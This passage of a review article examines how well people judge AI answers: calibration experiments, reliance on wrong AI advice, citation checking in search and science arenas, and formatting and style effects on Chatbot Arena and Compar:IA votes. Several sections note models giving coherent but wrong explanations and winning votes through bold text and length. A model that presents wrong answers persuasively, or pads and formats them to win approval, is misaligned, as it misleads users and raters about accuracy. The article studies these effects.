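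Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions, but this result needs more caution than the AUC result. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread roughly evenly over the model's confidence levels, so that each person would see easy and hard ones. The models were therefore right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, and a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would look overconfident. The share of right answers does not affect the AUC in this way, because the AUC compares right answers with wrong ones.

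In a second experiment, 179 people saw the models' answers with explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a line such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Although the answer to a given question was the same in every version, readers were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

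Reasons don't help readers tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, which is perhaps surprising, since a bad argument should reveal a wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates whatever text best fits that answer. If so, a wrong answer will come with a coherent argument, and a reader would need to know the subject to find the flaw.

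The second experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded, and readers responded to this as they do to an assertive tone. To simulate a model that expresses its real confidence, the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and their AUC rose for all three models. But knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't tell readers the right answer, and the answers they gave themselves on the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

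### Advice that is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy, using questions they expected the AI to get wrong. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. People rarely write about such details online, so a model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly.

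Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered these questions with or without access to the AI, and could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants had no money at stake. Of these participants, those without AI were right 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2%. In the only one of the three experiments that measured confidence, the average on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

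In that experiment, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the time, were wrong 55% of the time and were right 28% of the time. With AI, they declined 1% of the time, were wrong 89% and were right 10%. The additional wrong answers replaced right answers as well as admissions of ignorance.

The 9.2% score reflects how bad the advice was as much as how people used it. For each question, participants saw one of three answers that the researchers had recorded from the model. The study describes all 18 recorded answers as incorrect, but one of them, "green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle, is correct according to the study's own answer key. Another, which describes football shirts as white with blue trim, may also count, since the key lists "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore score between 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the shirt answer,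 so 9.2% is roughly what near-complete copying would produce.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the experiment that measured confidence, accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17% when people earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. They also asked for advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. But their confidence stayed at 73.5, and they declined to answer only 2% of the time. In a later experiment with the same payments, where the advice appeared automatically, people who saw it declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those who saw no advice.

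The drop from 27.5% to 9.2% is not an estimate of the average harm from AI advice, because Marcoccia and colleagues say they chose questions that the model failed. With another model, the same behaviour would have raised people's scores. In the study's sample replies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six questions. A confidence of 76 was far too high for Step 3.5 Flash but would be slightly low for a model that gets five out of six right.

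### When relying on the AI is reasonable

People often cannot judge a particular answer but have a fair idea of how often its source is right. If an AI is right 85% of the time on a type of question, and a person working alone is right 45% of the time, the person does best by following the AI unless they can tell when it is wrong. Their high confidence in each answer then reflects the AI's overall accuracy, and it isn't unreasonable just because a researcher chose to test them on answers the AI got wrong.

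Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments support this reply. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same as the model's (51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2). When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so overriding the model more often would probably have led these readers to make more mistakes.

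To weigh the benefit of reliance against the cost, an experiment has to include both good and bad advice and compare them with no advice. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this by secretly varying whether the AI was right. gentic.news' *Wharton Study*, a news report on the work, gives an accuracy of 45.8% for people working alone, 71.0% with correct AI advice and 31.5% with incorrect advice. Right advice therefore added about 25 percentage points and wrong advice took away about 14. On those figures, access to the AI would pay off whenever it was right more than 36% of the time:

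71.0 × a + 31.5 × (1 − a) = 45.8, so a ≈ 0.36

With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 67% of the time. This calculation assumes that people would use the advice in the same way whatever its error rate, and that all mistakes are equally serious. The second assumption fails for many medical questions, where one bad mistake can outweigh several pieces of useful advice. Access to the AI also raised people's confidence by 11.7 points, even when its answers were wrong, so they did not notice when following it had made their own answers worse.

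The other experiments provide less evidence on whether relying on AI leaves people better off. In the medical study, half of the AI answers shown to readers came from the inaccurate group, and nobody checked whether following an answer would have left readers better or worse off. The film questions show that people will give up an answer they would have got right. It is sensible to swap an answer you are 30% sure of for one you think is 76% likely to be right, but people were wrong to think the AI's answer was that likely to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

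The choice of questions can make people agree with wrong AI answers more often than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an AI's answer without explanations or sources agreed with it 78.2% of the time when it was wrong and 67.2% when it was right. They were also more confident and quicker when the answer was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the one that people already found plausible. They warn that the pattern probably comes from these questions and would not hold generally.

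Some users also rely on AI less when the stakes are high. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people who use AI for news, all of whom preferred it to going directly to a publisher. They knew that the answers were imperfect and thought the convenience was worth it, but still turned to established outlets for high-stakes stories. Twenty interviews cannot show how common this is, and people may not describe their habits accurately.

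Accepting every answer because the model is usually right may be sensible for a user, but a rater who does this provides no information about which answers are accurate.

### Expert readers

Knowledge of the subject ought to help readers judge accuracy. Wu and Aji's "experts" did much better than the crowd, but their expertise was mainly in English. Direct comparisons of lay people and subject specialists on the same AI answers are harder to find.

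In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who thought they knew a topic were little better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than people who didn't. Participants who expected to score above 50% on a topic had an AUC of 0.60, and the rest had 0.58, a difference that was not significant. In both groups, participants' confidence differed from the model's actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence about real experts, since most participants had no specialist training and typically expected to get only 30% to 45% of such questions right.

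The physicians in the medical study sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, which lay readers could barely do. However, the study used the physicians' grades as the ground truth, so it cannot measure how often the physicians were wrong. They gave harsher grades to answers labelled as AI, which suggests that their grades were sometimes wrong.

Specialists can check things that lay readers cannot. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) examined how domain experts judged AI answers about scholarly papers. One expert went back to the paper to see whether the system had drawn on the right sections, and another knew that two states described in the answer were incompatible. Most preferred the system to admit it didn't know rather than give an unreliable answer. Some worried that believable errors would mislead other readers, especially the general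 public. The study is qualitative, so it shows how experts find errors but not how many they miss.

Even experts who have had training on AI miss some of its errors. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for one group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free suggestions, although only about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

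## Do readers check whether citations support the claims?

Readers who don't know a subject can still check a cited answer by opening the source and looking for the claim. This only tests whether the answer is faithful to the source, which may itself be wrong, but it would catch a lot of invented detail. Votes between cited answers suggest that general users seldom check. They prefer answers with more citations, almost regardless of whether the cited pages support the claims. Researchers judging answers in their own fields do favour well-supported citations, although they may not be opening the sources either.

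### Votes on chatbots that search the web

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous models with web search. The answers appeared side by side, with clickable citations and an expandable list of references. Users could vote at any point for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In seven weeks, the site collected about 24,000 conversations from 11,650 users in 136 countries, and about half included a vote. Only 19% of the questions asked for a specific fact. The rest asked for things like product recommendations, market analysis and help with software.

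To check whether the citations supported the claims, Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages, more than 20,000 documents in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the page cited for it. It then used the page's text to label whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

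The researchers counted the pairs of each kind in both answers and added the differences to a Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind arena rankings. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no significant effect. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in either supporting or irrelevant citations, on the model's normalised scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

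Neither coefficient is very informative alone, because longer answers contain more claims, and so more citations of both kinds, and users also preferred longer answers (0.334). Miroyan and colleagues do not describe adjusting this regression for length. The gap between the two coefficients is more informative, because length should affect both. If users had opened the sources and penalised answers for irrelevant ones, the coefficient for irrelevant citations should have been well below the one for supporting citations.

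Labelling errors could also have narrowed the gap. Miroyan and colleagues told Gemini to label a claim "irrelevant" only if it was completely unrelated to the cited page. If an answer says that a laptop's battery lasts 12 hours and cites a review of that laptop that never mentions the battery, none of the three labels fits well. Among the pairs Gemini labelled irrelevant, the researchers found loosely related sources, invented connections, and inferences that went slightly beyond the page. They had people check a subset of the labels but give no error rate, so mislabelled pairs may account for some of the similarity between 0.29 and 0.27.

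Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but they are probably rare, which would make the estimate imprecise, so this result does not show that users overlook them.

Users' votes did vary with the kind of site cited, which users can often see without opening the page. Citations to technology sites (0.073), blogs and forums (0.061) and social media (0.057) were associated with more votes, and citations to Wikipedia with fewer (−0.071). This doesn't necessarily mean that users judge an answer by its web addresses. In one example, an answer to a question about sports news cited Wikipedia and lost to one that cited a news outlet with more recent information.

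One experiment suggests that visible citations are not the whole explanation. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in a general chat arena and hid the citations. Across 544 contests, the two versions did about equally well, but users preferred the version with search on factual questions (p = 0.012). Search greatly improves the accuracy of Gemini models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so the version users preferred was probably also the more accurate one. Still, users may have been responding to the exact dates and figures that search tends to add, without knowing whether they were right.

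The votes poorly reflected differences in accuracy between the search-equipped systems. Ten of these systems scored between 89% and 93% on 500 SimpleQA questions, but their win rates in the arena ranged from 29% to 67%. GPT-4o mini with search had the lowest win rate, although its accuracy (91.2%) was slightly higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (90.6%), which had the highest win rate. The accuracy scores are too close to rank the systems, so users must have based their votes on something else, possibly including accuracy on harder questions.

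### Researchers judging answers about papers

Supporting and irrelevant citations had opposite effects in *SciArena*, a similar arena for scientific questions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 graduate students and PhD students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and trained them for an hour. The students asked questions about research and chose between two answers with citations. For each question, both models received the same 30 excerpts from papers, and another model put their answers into the same plain format.

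Zhao and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, label the citations in the answers from 3,000 votes. They then estimated the same kind of regression and compared several of the results with those from Search Arena:

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
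| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The gap between supporting and unsupporting citations is 0.02 in Search Arena and 0.31 in SciArena. Search Arena's labels matched each citation to a single claim, while SciArena's compared it with everything the answer said about that source. Even with different labelling methods, the difference between the two gaps is large, and it is good evidence that the researchers' votes in SciArena tracked citation support.

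They could have done this without checking any sources. An answer that misunderstands the question tends to cite papers that don't fit, and a researcher can reject it as off topic by reading only the text. A researcher may also know a cited paper well enough to notice that it is cited in the wrong place. The regression accounts for some models being better than others overall, but it can't separate the effect of a bad citation from the effects of other faults in the same answer.

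### Variety, number and mismatched references

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and 169 from a smaller dataset in *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025). For the smaller dataset, 31 annotators, nearly all PhD students, judged answers in their fields for $25 an hour. Hou and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the other features constant. The effects below are in percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation in the feature, with 95% intervals in brackets.

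| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| More citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.05) |
| More mismatched references | not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |

The researchers preferred more varied sources but fewer citations. These preferences are compatible because of how Hou and colleagues measured variety. They used the Shannon index, which adds up −p·log₂(p) over the sources, where p is each source's share of the citations. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. If it cites each of them twice, the number of citations doubles but the index is still 2. If five of those eight citations go to one paper and one to each of the others, the index falls to about 1.5. With variety held constant, a higher count largely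 means citing the same papers again, which researchers may find cluttered.

This may also explain why Zhao and colleagues found that the number of citations had a small positive effect in their analysis of SciArena, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one. An answer with more citations usually draws on more papers. If researchers like that variety rather than the number of citations itself, the number will look beneficial until the analysis accounts for variety separately.

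ResearchQA answers use numbered citations with a reference list at the end, and sometimes a number has no entry in the list, or an entry has no number in the text. Annotators were less likely to choose answers with more of these mismatches, which looks more like checking. But they could find a mismatch by comparing the text with the reference list. To find an unsupported claim, they would have to open the paper, locate the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their results do not show that researchers verify support.

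The size of the mismatch effect is also uncertain. All 169 comparisons were between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis did not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model produced more mismatches and also gave worse answers in other ways, some of the 10 points would reflect those other faults. Yifei and colleagues also had the annotators rate how well each answer covered a list of specific points, some about citing particular papers. This may have made the annotators pay more attention to the references than they normally would.

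Hou and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on four LLM judges, in which they altered only an answer's reference list. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the years lowered the judges' preference for the answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title had the wrong link, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the four judges. The judges had no access to the sources, so it is not surprising that they reacted more to errors they could see in the list itself. Repeating the experiment with people who could open the sources would directly test whether readers check citations.

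### Why general users and researchers differ

Expertise probably explains part of why the two groups responded differently to irrelevant citations. A general user asking about an unfamiliar product cannot know what a cited page contains without reading it, whereas a researcher may already know the paper. Some experts also go back to the paper to check an answer, as the interviews in *An Expert Schema* showed.

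Access to the sources is a less convincing explanation. Hou and colleagues point out that annotators in both of their datasets could consult the cited sources, but Search Arena users could also click on the citations. The annotators may have had more reason to check them, because judging the answers was their task, while most visitors to a public website presumably wanted an answer. None of the analyses includes a record of which sources people opened, so we can't tell how often either group consulted them.

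The questions were also different. In SciArena, about a quarter were about the state of the art in a field and another 5% requested papers, so the choice of papers was a large part of the answer. A researcher could therefore object to an irrelevant paper as a fault in the content, without checking citations. An irrelevant link at the end of a sentence does little harm to someone choosing a laptop if the recommendation seems sensible.

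Citation counts also meant different things in the two arenas. Search Arena's systems did their own searching, so an answer with more citations may have drawn on more information. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests when set to retrieve more from the web, and 57.6% at the medium setting. Users who preferred heavily cited answers may have been rewarding better research. In SciArena, both models worked from the same excerpts, so extra citations were a weaker sign of extra research.

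Zhao and colleagues' analysis is the better comparison for the 0.29 and 0.27 from Search Arena, because it measured support. Hou and colleagues' results are not directly comparable, because variety, number and mismatches are all properties of the answer's own text. Miroyan and colleagues warn that their analysis is purely correlational. The same is true of the other two analyses of human votes.

### Readers with the text in front of them

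People may do better when they don't have to look for the source. A small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, although it did not involve citations. The paper develops an assistant that decides when to ask a user what an ambiguous question means. Eight annotators from a university saw pairs of answers to the same question, along with the grounding text for the intended meaning, and judged which answer was better.

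The annotators made 96 comparisons and called 39 of them ties. In the other 57, they agreed with a correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% interval 59% to 82%). If each tie counts as half an agreement, the agreement rate over all 96 comparisons is 63%.

An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored correctness by comparing each answer with a reference answer. It penalised contradictions and omissions but also rewarded correct answers that went into more depth than the reference, so an annotator who disagreed with it may still have picked the more accurate answer. No group judged the answers without the grounding text, so the test can't show how much the text helped.

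In another part of the study, annotators read a description of what the user had meant and judged whether the assistant's final answer would have satisfied the user. In ten cases, they accepted an answer that a simulated user, played by a language model, had rejected. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues attribute six of these rejections to answers that seemed satisfactory but conflicted with the description. The annotators accepted those six answers even though they had the information they needed to notice the conflict.

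## Votes in public model comparisons respond to presentation

Search Arena and SciArena follow the method of Chatbot Arena, an older public website where anyone can compare two chatbots on any question. Journalists and developers often treat the rankings from these arenas as a measure of how good a model is. The votes follow capability to some extent, but they also vary with bold text, length and the way the words appear on the screen. Few studies have checked whether the winning answers are more accurate.

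### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. As in Search Arena, visitors choose between two anonymous answers, or vote for a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it. Arena, the company that now runs the site, reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

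A simple win percentage would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. This method fits all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter, whereas the Elo method that Wu and Aji used updates the ratings after each comparison. Arenas usually convert the strengths to a chess-like scale by multiplying them by 400/ln 10 and adding a constant. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance (1/(1 + 10^(−100/400))) of winning a vote that picks one of the two answers. This is the chance that a person will prefer its answer, which may differ from the chance that its answer is more accurate.

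A rating also depends on which version of a model a developer chooses to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Ratings contain random error, so the highest of 27 will tend to be too high even if all the variants are equally good. LMArena disputes several of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and argues that this selection bias disappears quickly as new votes come in.

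### Adding presentation to the model

Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang introduced "style control", the usual way of separating style from substance in these votes, in LMSYS's *Does style matter* (2024). (LMSYS is the research organisation that ran Chatbot Arena at the time.) They added terms for presentation to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …))

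Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, measured in standard deviations, and each γ is that feature's weight. If longer answers win more often than expected from the models' strengths, length gets a positive weight, and the estimated strength of a model that writes long answers falls.

LMSYS adjusted its model rankings for answer length, headers, bold text and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, while the other three weights were between 0.019 and 0.031. Between two equally strong models, a one-standard-deviation lead in length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to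 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

### The French votes

The French government runs a similar arena, Compar:IA, which had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). *What Wins a Vote* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the most detailed study of presentation so far, analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked one answer over the other. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers reconstructed the text on screen when the person voted and measured only that. Otherwise, a later reply could appear to explain an earlier vote.

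The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation lead in each feature changed an answer's odds of winning, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
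| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so an 11% increase in the odds raises a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%. This is equivalent to about 18 rating points. The effect on one vote is small, but a model that always formats heavily will benefit in most of its contests.

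The estimate for bold text shrinks across the table because the features tend to appear together. A long answer usually has more headers, lists and bold text than a short one, so a regression that includes only bold text attributes their combined effect to bold text. The full model has thirteen features and covers only the 127,092 votes with no missing measurements. On those votes, the formatting-only estimate for bold text is 20.4%, so the fall to 11.0% comes from the added features, not the smaller sample.

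Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary variety by counting the different words in each run of 50 words, dividing by 50, and averaging the results. The same ratio for a whole answer would fall as the answer got longer, because long texts repeat words, but the 50-word version has almost no correlation with length. Nobody can see this kind of variety at a glance, so the result suggests that many voters read at least part of the answers. The result may also partly reflect specific names and technical terms, which can make an answer more informative but can also be wrong. Leaving out capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names, reduced the estimate from 16.8% to 13.3%.

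Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the full model, it raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one prompt and by 3.1% when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on formatting once they have seen more of each model's work. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may be more careful readers or ask different kinds of questions.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The live site has its own adjustment for length and formatting, which in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

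### Whether the adjustment removes bias or quality

The adjusted ranking, which puts GPT-5.3 at the top instead of 47th, looks more plausible. To test whether it is also a better measure of capability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw votes | Formatting adjusted | Full adjustment |
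|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
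| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. None of these changes was clearly different from zero, and the seven rows are not independent because many models appear in several of them, so the data don't show that adjustment makes the ranking worse. But if presentation mainly misled voters, removing its effect should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks, and there is no sign that it did. The largest moves on the live site remain untested because GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium had no matching entry in the Epoch index.

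The raw votes correlated at 0.72 and 0.75 with the two benchmarks that cover the most models, so voters and benchmarks rank models in broadly similar ways. But these correlations are at the level of whole models, and a ranking can be roughly right even if many individual votes go to the less accurate answer.

Adjusting ratings for length can also remove credit for real quality. Suppose someone asks which documents a passport application needs. One model lists all five in 200 words, and another lists three of them in 80. A voter who cares only about completeness will choose the first. The regression doesn't measure completeness, so over many such votes it will give length a positive weight, and the model with the complete answers will lose rating points because they are longer. LMSYS similarly warned about its own method that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better.

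One result in the French data fits this explanation. Among answers of below-median length, being one standard deviation longer than the competing answer raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Extra text is more likely to supply missing information when an answer is short. But people might also like longer answers up to a point, and these data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and running experiments that change the formatting but not the content.

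### Identical words, different votes

A fault on Compar:IA's server produced something close to such an experiment, though it changed how quickly the text appeared rather than its formatting. From March 2026, the site stored answers to save money. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random between generating a new answer and showing a stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them. The developers intended stored answers to appear gradually too, but the fault shortened the pauses in their display, and the median stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear.

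Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, found that appearing all at once lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points, compared with new answers to the same prompt. The 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once.

Voters could give reasons for their votes. They were 7 points more likely to call a text incorrect, and 23 points less likely to call it complete, when it appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually. The text was the same in both cases, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The reasons were optional, and some voters may have picked a winner first and then looked for a justification. Even so, anyone using these reasons to measure accuracy would record more errors when the text appeared all at once.

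This is much stronger evidence than a regression on formatting that presentation changes votes, because the site chose the form of delivery at random. The effect may be a different size elsewhere, since ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers in the random draw, and many were short questions such as what the capital of France is. Part of the drop in thumbs-up also came from the contrast with a second answer that was still appearing. When both answers appeared at once, the thumbs-up rate for each was 1.4 percentage points below the 5.6% in ordinary contests, instead of 3.0 points below.

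### Checking the facts behind the votes

Most arena prompts, such as requests for advice, a poem or a plan, have no ground truth. Even when a prompt has a factual answer, the vote doesn't record whether either model got it right. A win may mean that the other answer contained a serious error, that both were right and one was clearer, or that both were wrong, and someone has to check the answers to find out which.

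Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked the facts with a search engine before choosing the better answer, which took three to five minutes per contest. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these rates to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

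These agreement figures are weaker evidence of vote quality than the paper suggests, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the contests. Voters preferred it 76% to 81% of the time and the students 83% to 89%, so two people choosing it at those rates would often agree even if neither read the answers. If we ignore ties and treat every judgement as a choice between the two models, chance alone would produce agreement of about 67% to 75%. After correcting for chance, agreement between voters and students (Cohen's kappa) ranges from about −0.1 to 0.4. The two students also agree only modestly with each other, at about 0.5 and 0.2. A better test would use closely matched models and record which answers contained errors as well as which answer the checker preferred.

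A similar check in Search Arena found 68% agreement between users and experts on 100 votes, excluding ties, and Miroyan and colleagues say they do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Surge AI reports disagreeing with 52% of 500 arena votes. That figure is weak evidence, because the company sells human evaluation data and so has a commercial interest in criticising arenas. The disagreements also may not involve factual errors.

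Voters with relevant expertise care about accuracy but often give other reasons for their choice. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians on their own medical questions. Clinicians explained 153 of these votes, mentioning depth and detail in about a third of the explanations and accuracy in about a fifth. One clinician rejected an answer because it described a feature that wasn't in an image of brain tissue. Clinicians who mentioned detail may have thought that both answers were accurate, so these figures don't show that accuracy mattered less to them. Bold text and lists had a significant effect on the clinicians' votes. Length had no significant effect after accounting for the model and formatting, but the estimate was imprecise.

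Some voters may not read the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day arena, held at a conference and online, that counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained.

In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that style control estimates how much presentation sways people, whereas the new adjustment checks claims in the answers for errors. Arena warns that a long answer with many facts may win a vote and also introduce errors. It found the lowest accuracy in legal and government questions. Matching the checked claims to individual votes would show how often the less accurate answer wins.

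There is also an optimistic view. Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, argue that pairwise comparisons can reveal which models are more accurate. A hypothetical example shows how this could work even if most voters are poor at spotting errors. Suppose model A answers 80% of factual questions correctly and model B 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Only A is right on 24% of questions, and only B on 14%. If voters choose the right answer 60% of the time in those cases, and choose at random when both are right or both are wrong, A will win

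0.62 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.4 = 51%

of the votes. With about 10,000 votes, an arena could detect that A is better. But a 51% win rate is a lead of only 7 rating points, and in the French data a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was worth about 18. If B used noticeably more bold text, it could rank above A despite being less accurate.

### Voters became harder to please

Votes from different years also reflect different standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu, who also studied Compar:IA's stored answers, examined 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). They included only pairs of models whose versions had stayed the same, so that updates couldn't explain a change in the votes.

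For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among repeat voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address, so stricter newcomers can't explain the whole rise. People who first voted later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first vote.

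Harder questions could have the same effect. The public data contain no prompts, but they include labels for language, difficulty and subject. Controlling for these barely changed the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English questions.

In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes, those that chose one answer over the other, did not change, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.91 points a month. Arena rankings can therefore stay fairly consistent while people's approval of the same models falls. Across the whole site, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in the first month and 20.6% in the last, even though the models improved a great deal.

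The votes can't show whether people wanted better answers or noticed more flaws. If they noticed more, their false approval rate may also have fallen. Either way, an approval rate from 2023 isn't directly comparable with a later one. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in every round of evaluation and subtracting the change in their scores. When they estimated the monthly change from other pairs of models and subtracted it, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

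## Programmers' ratings of code compared with test results

Votes on chatbot answers rarely come with a record of which answer was right, but code can often be run against a set of tests. Researchers who compare people's judgements of code with test results find that programmers consider a lot of failing code useful, and that the maintainers of software projects reject a lot of code that passes. These judgements aren't necessarily mistakes, because incorrect code can still be useful, correct code may not be good enough for a project to accept, and the tests themselves are sometimes wrong.

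### Three questions about each program

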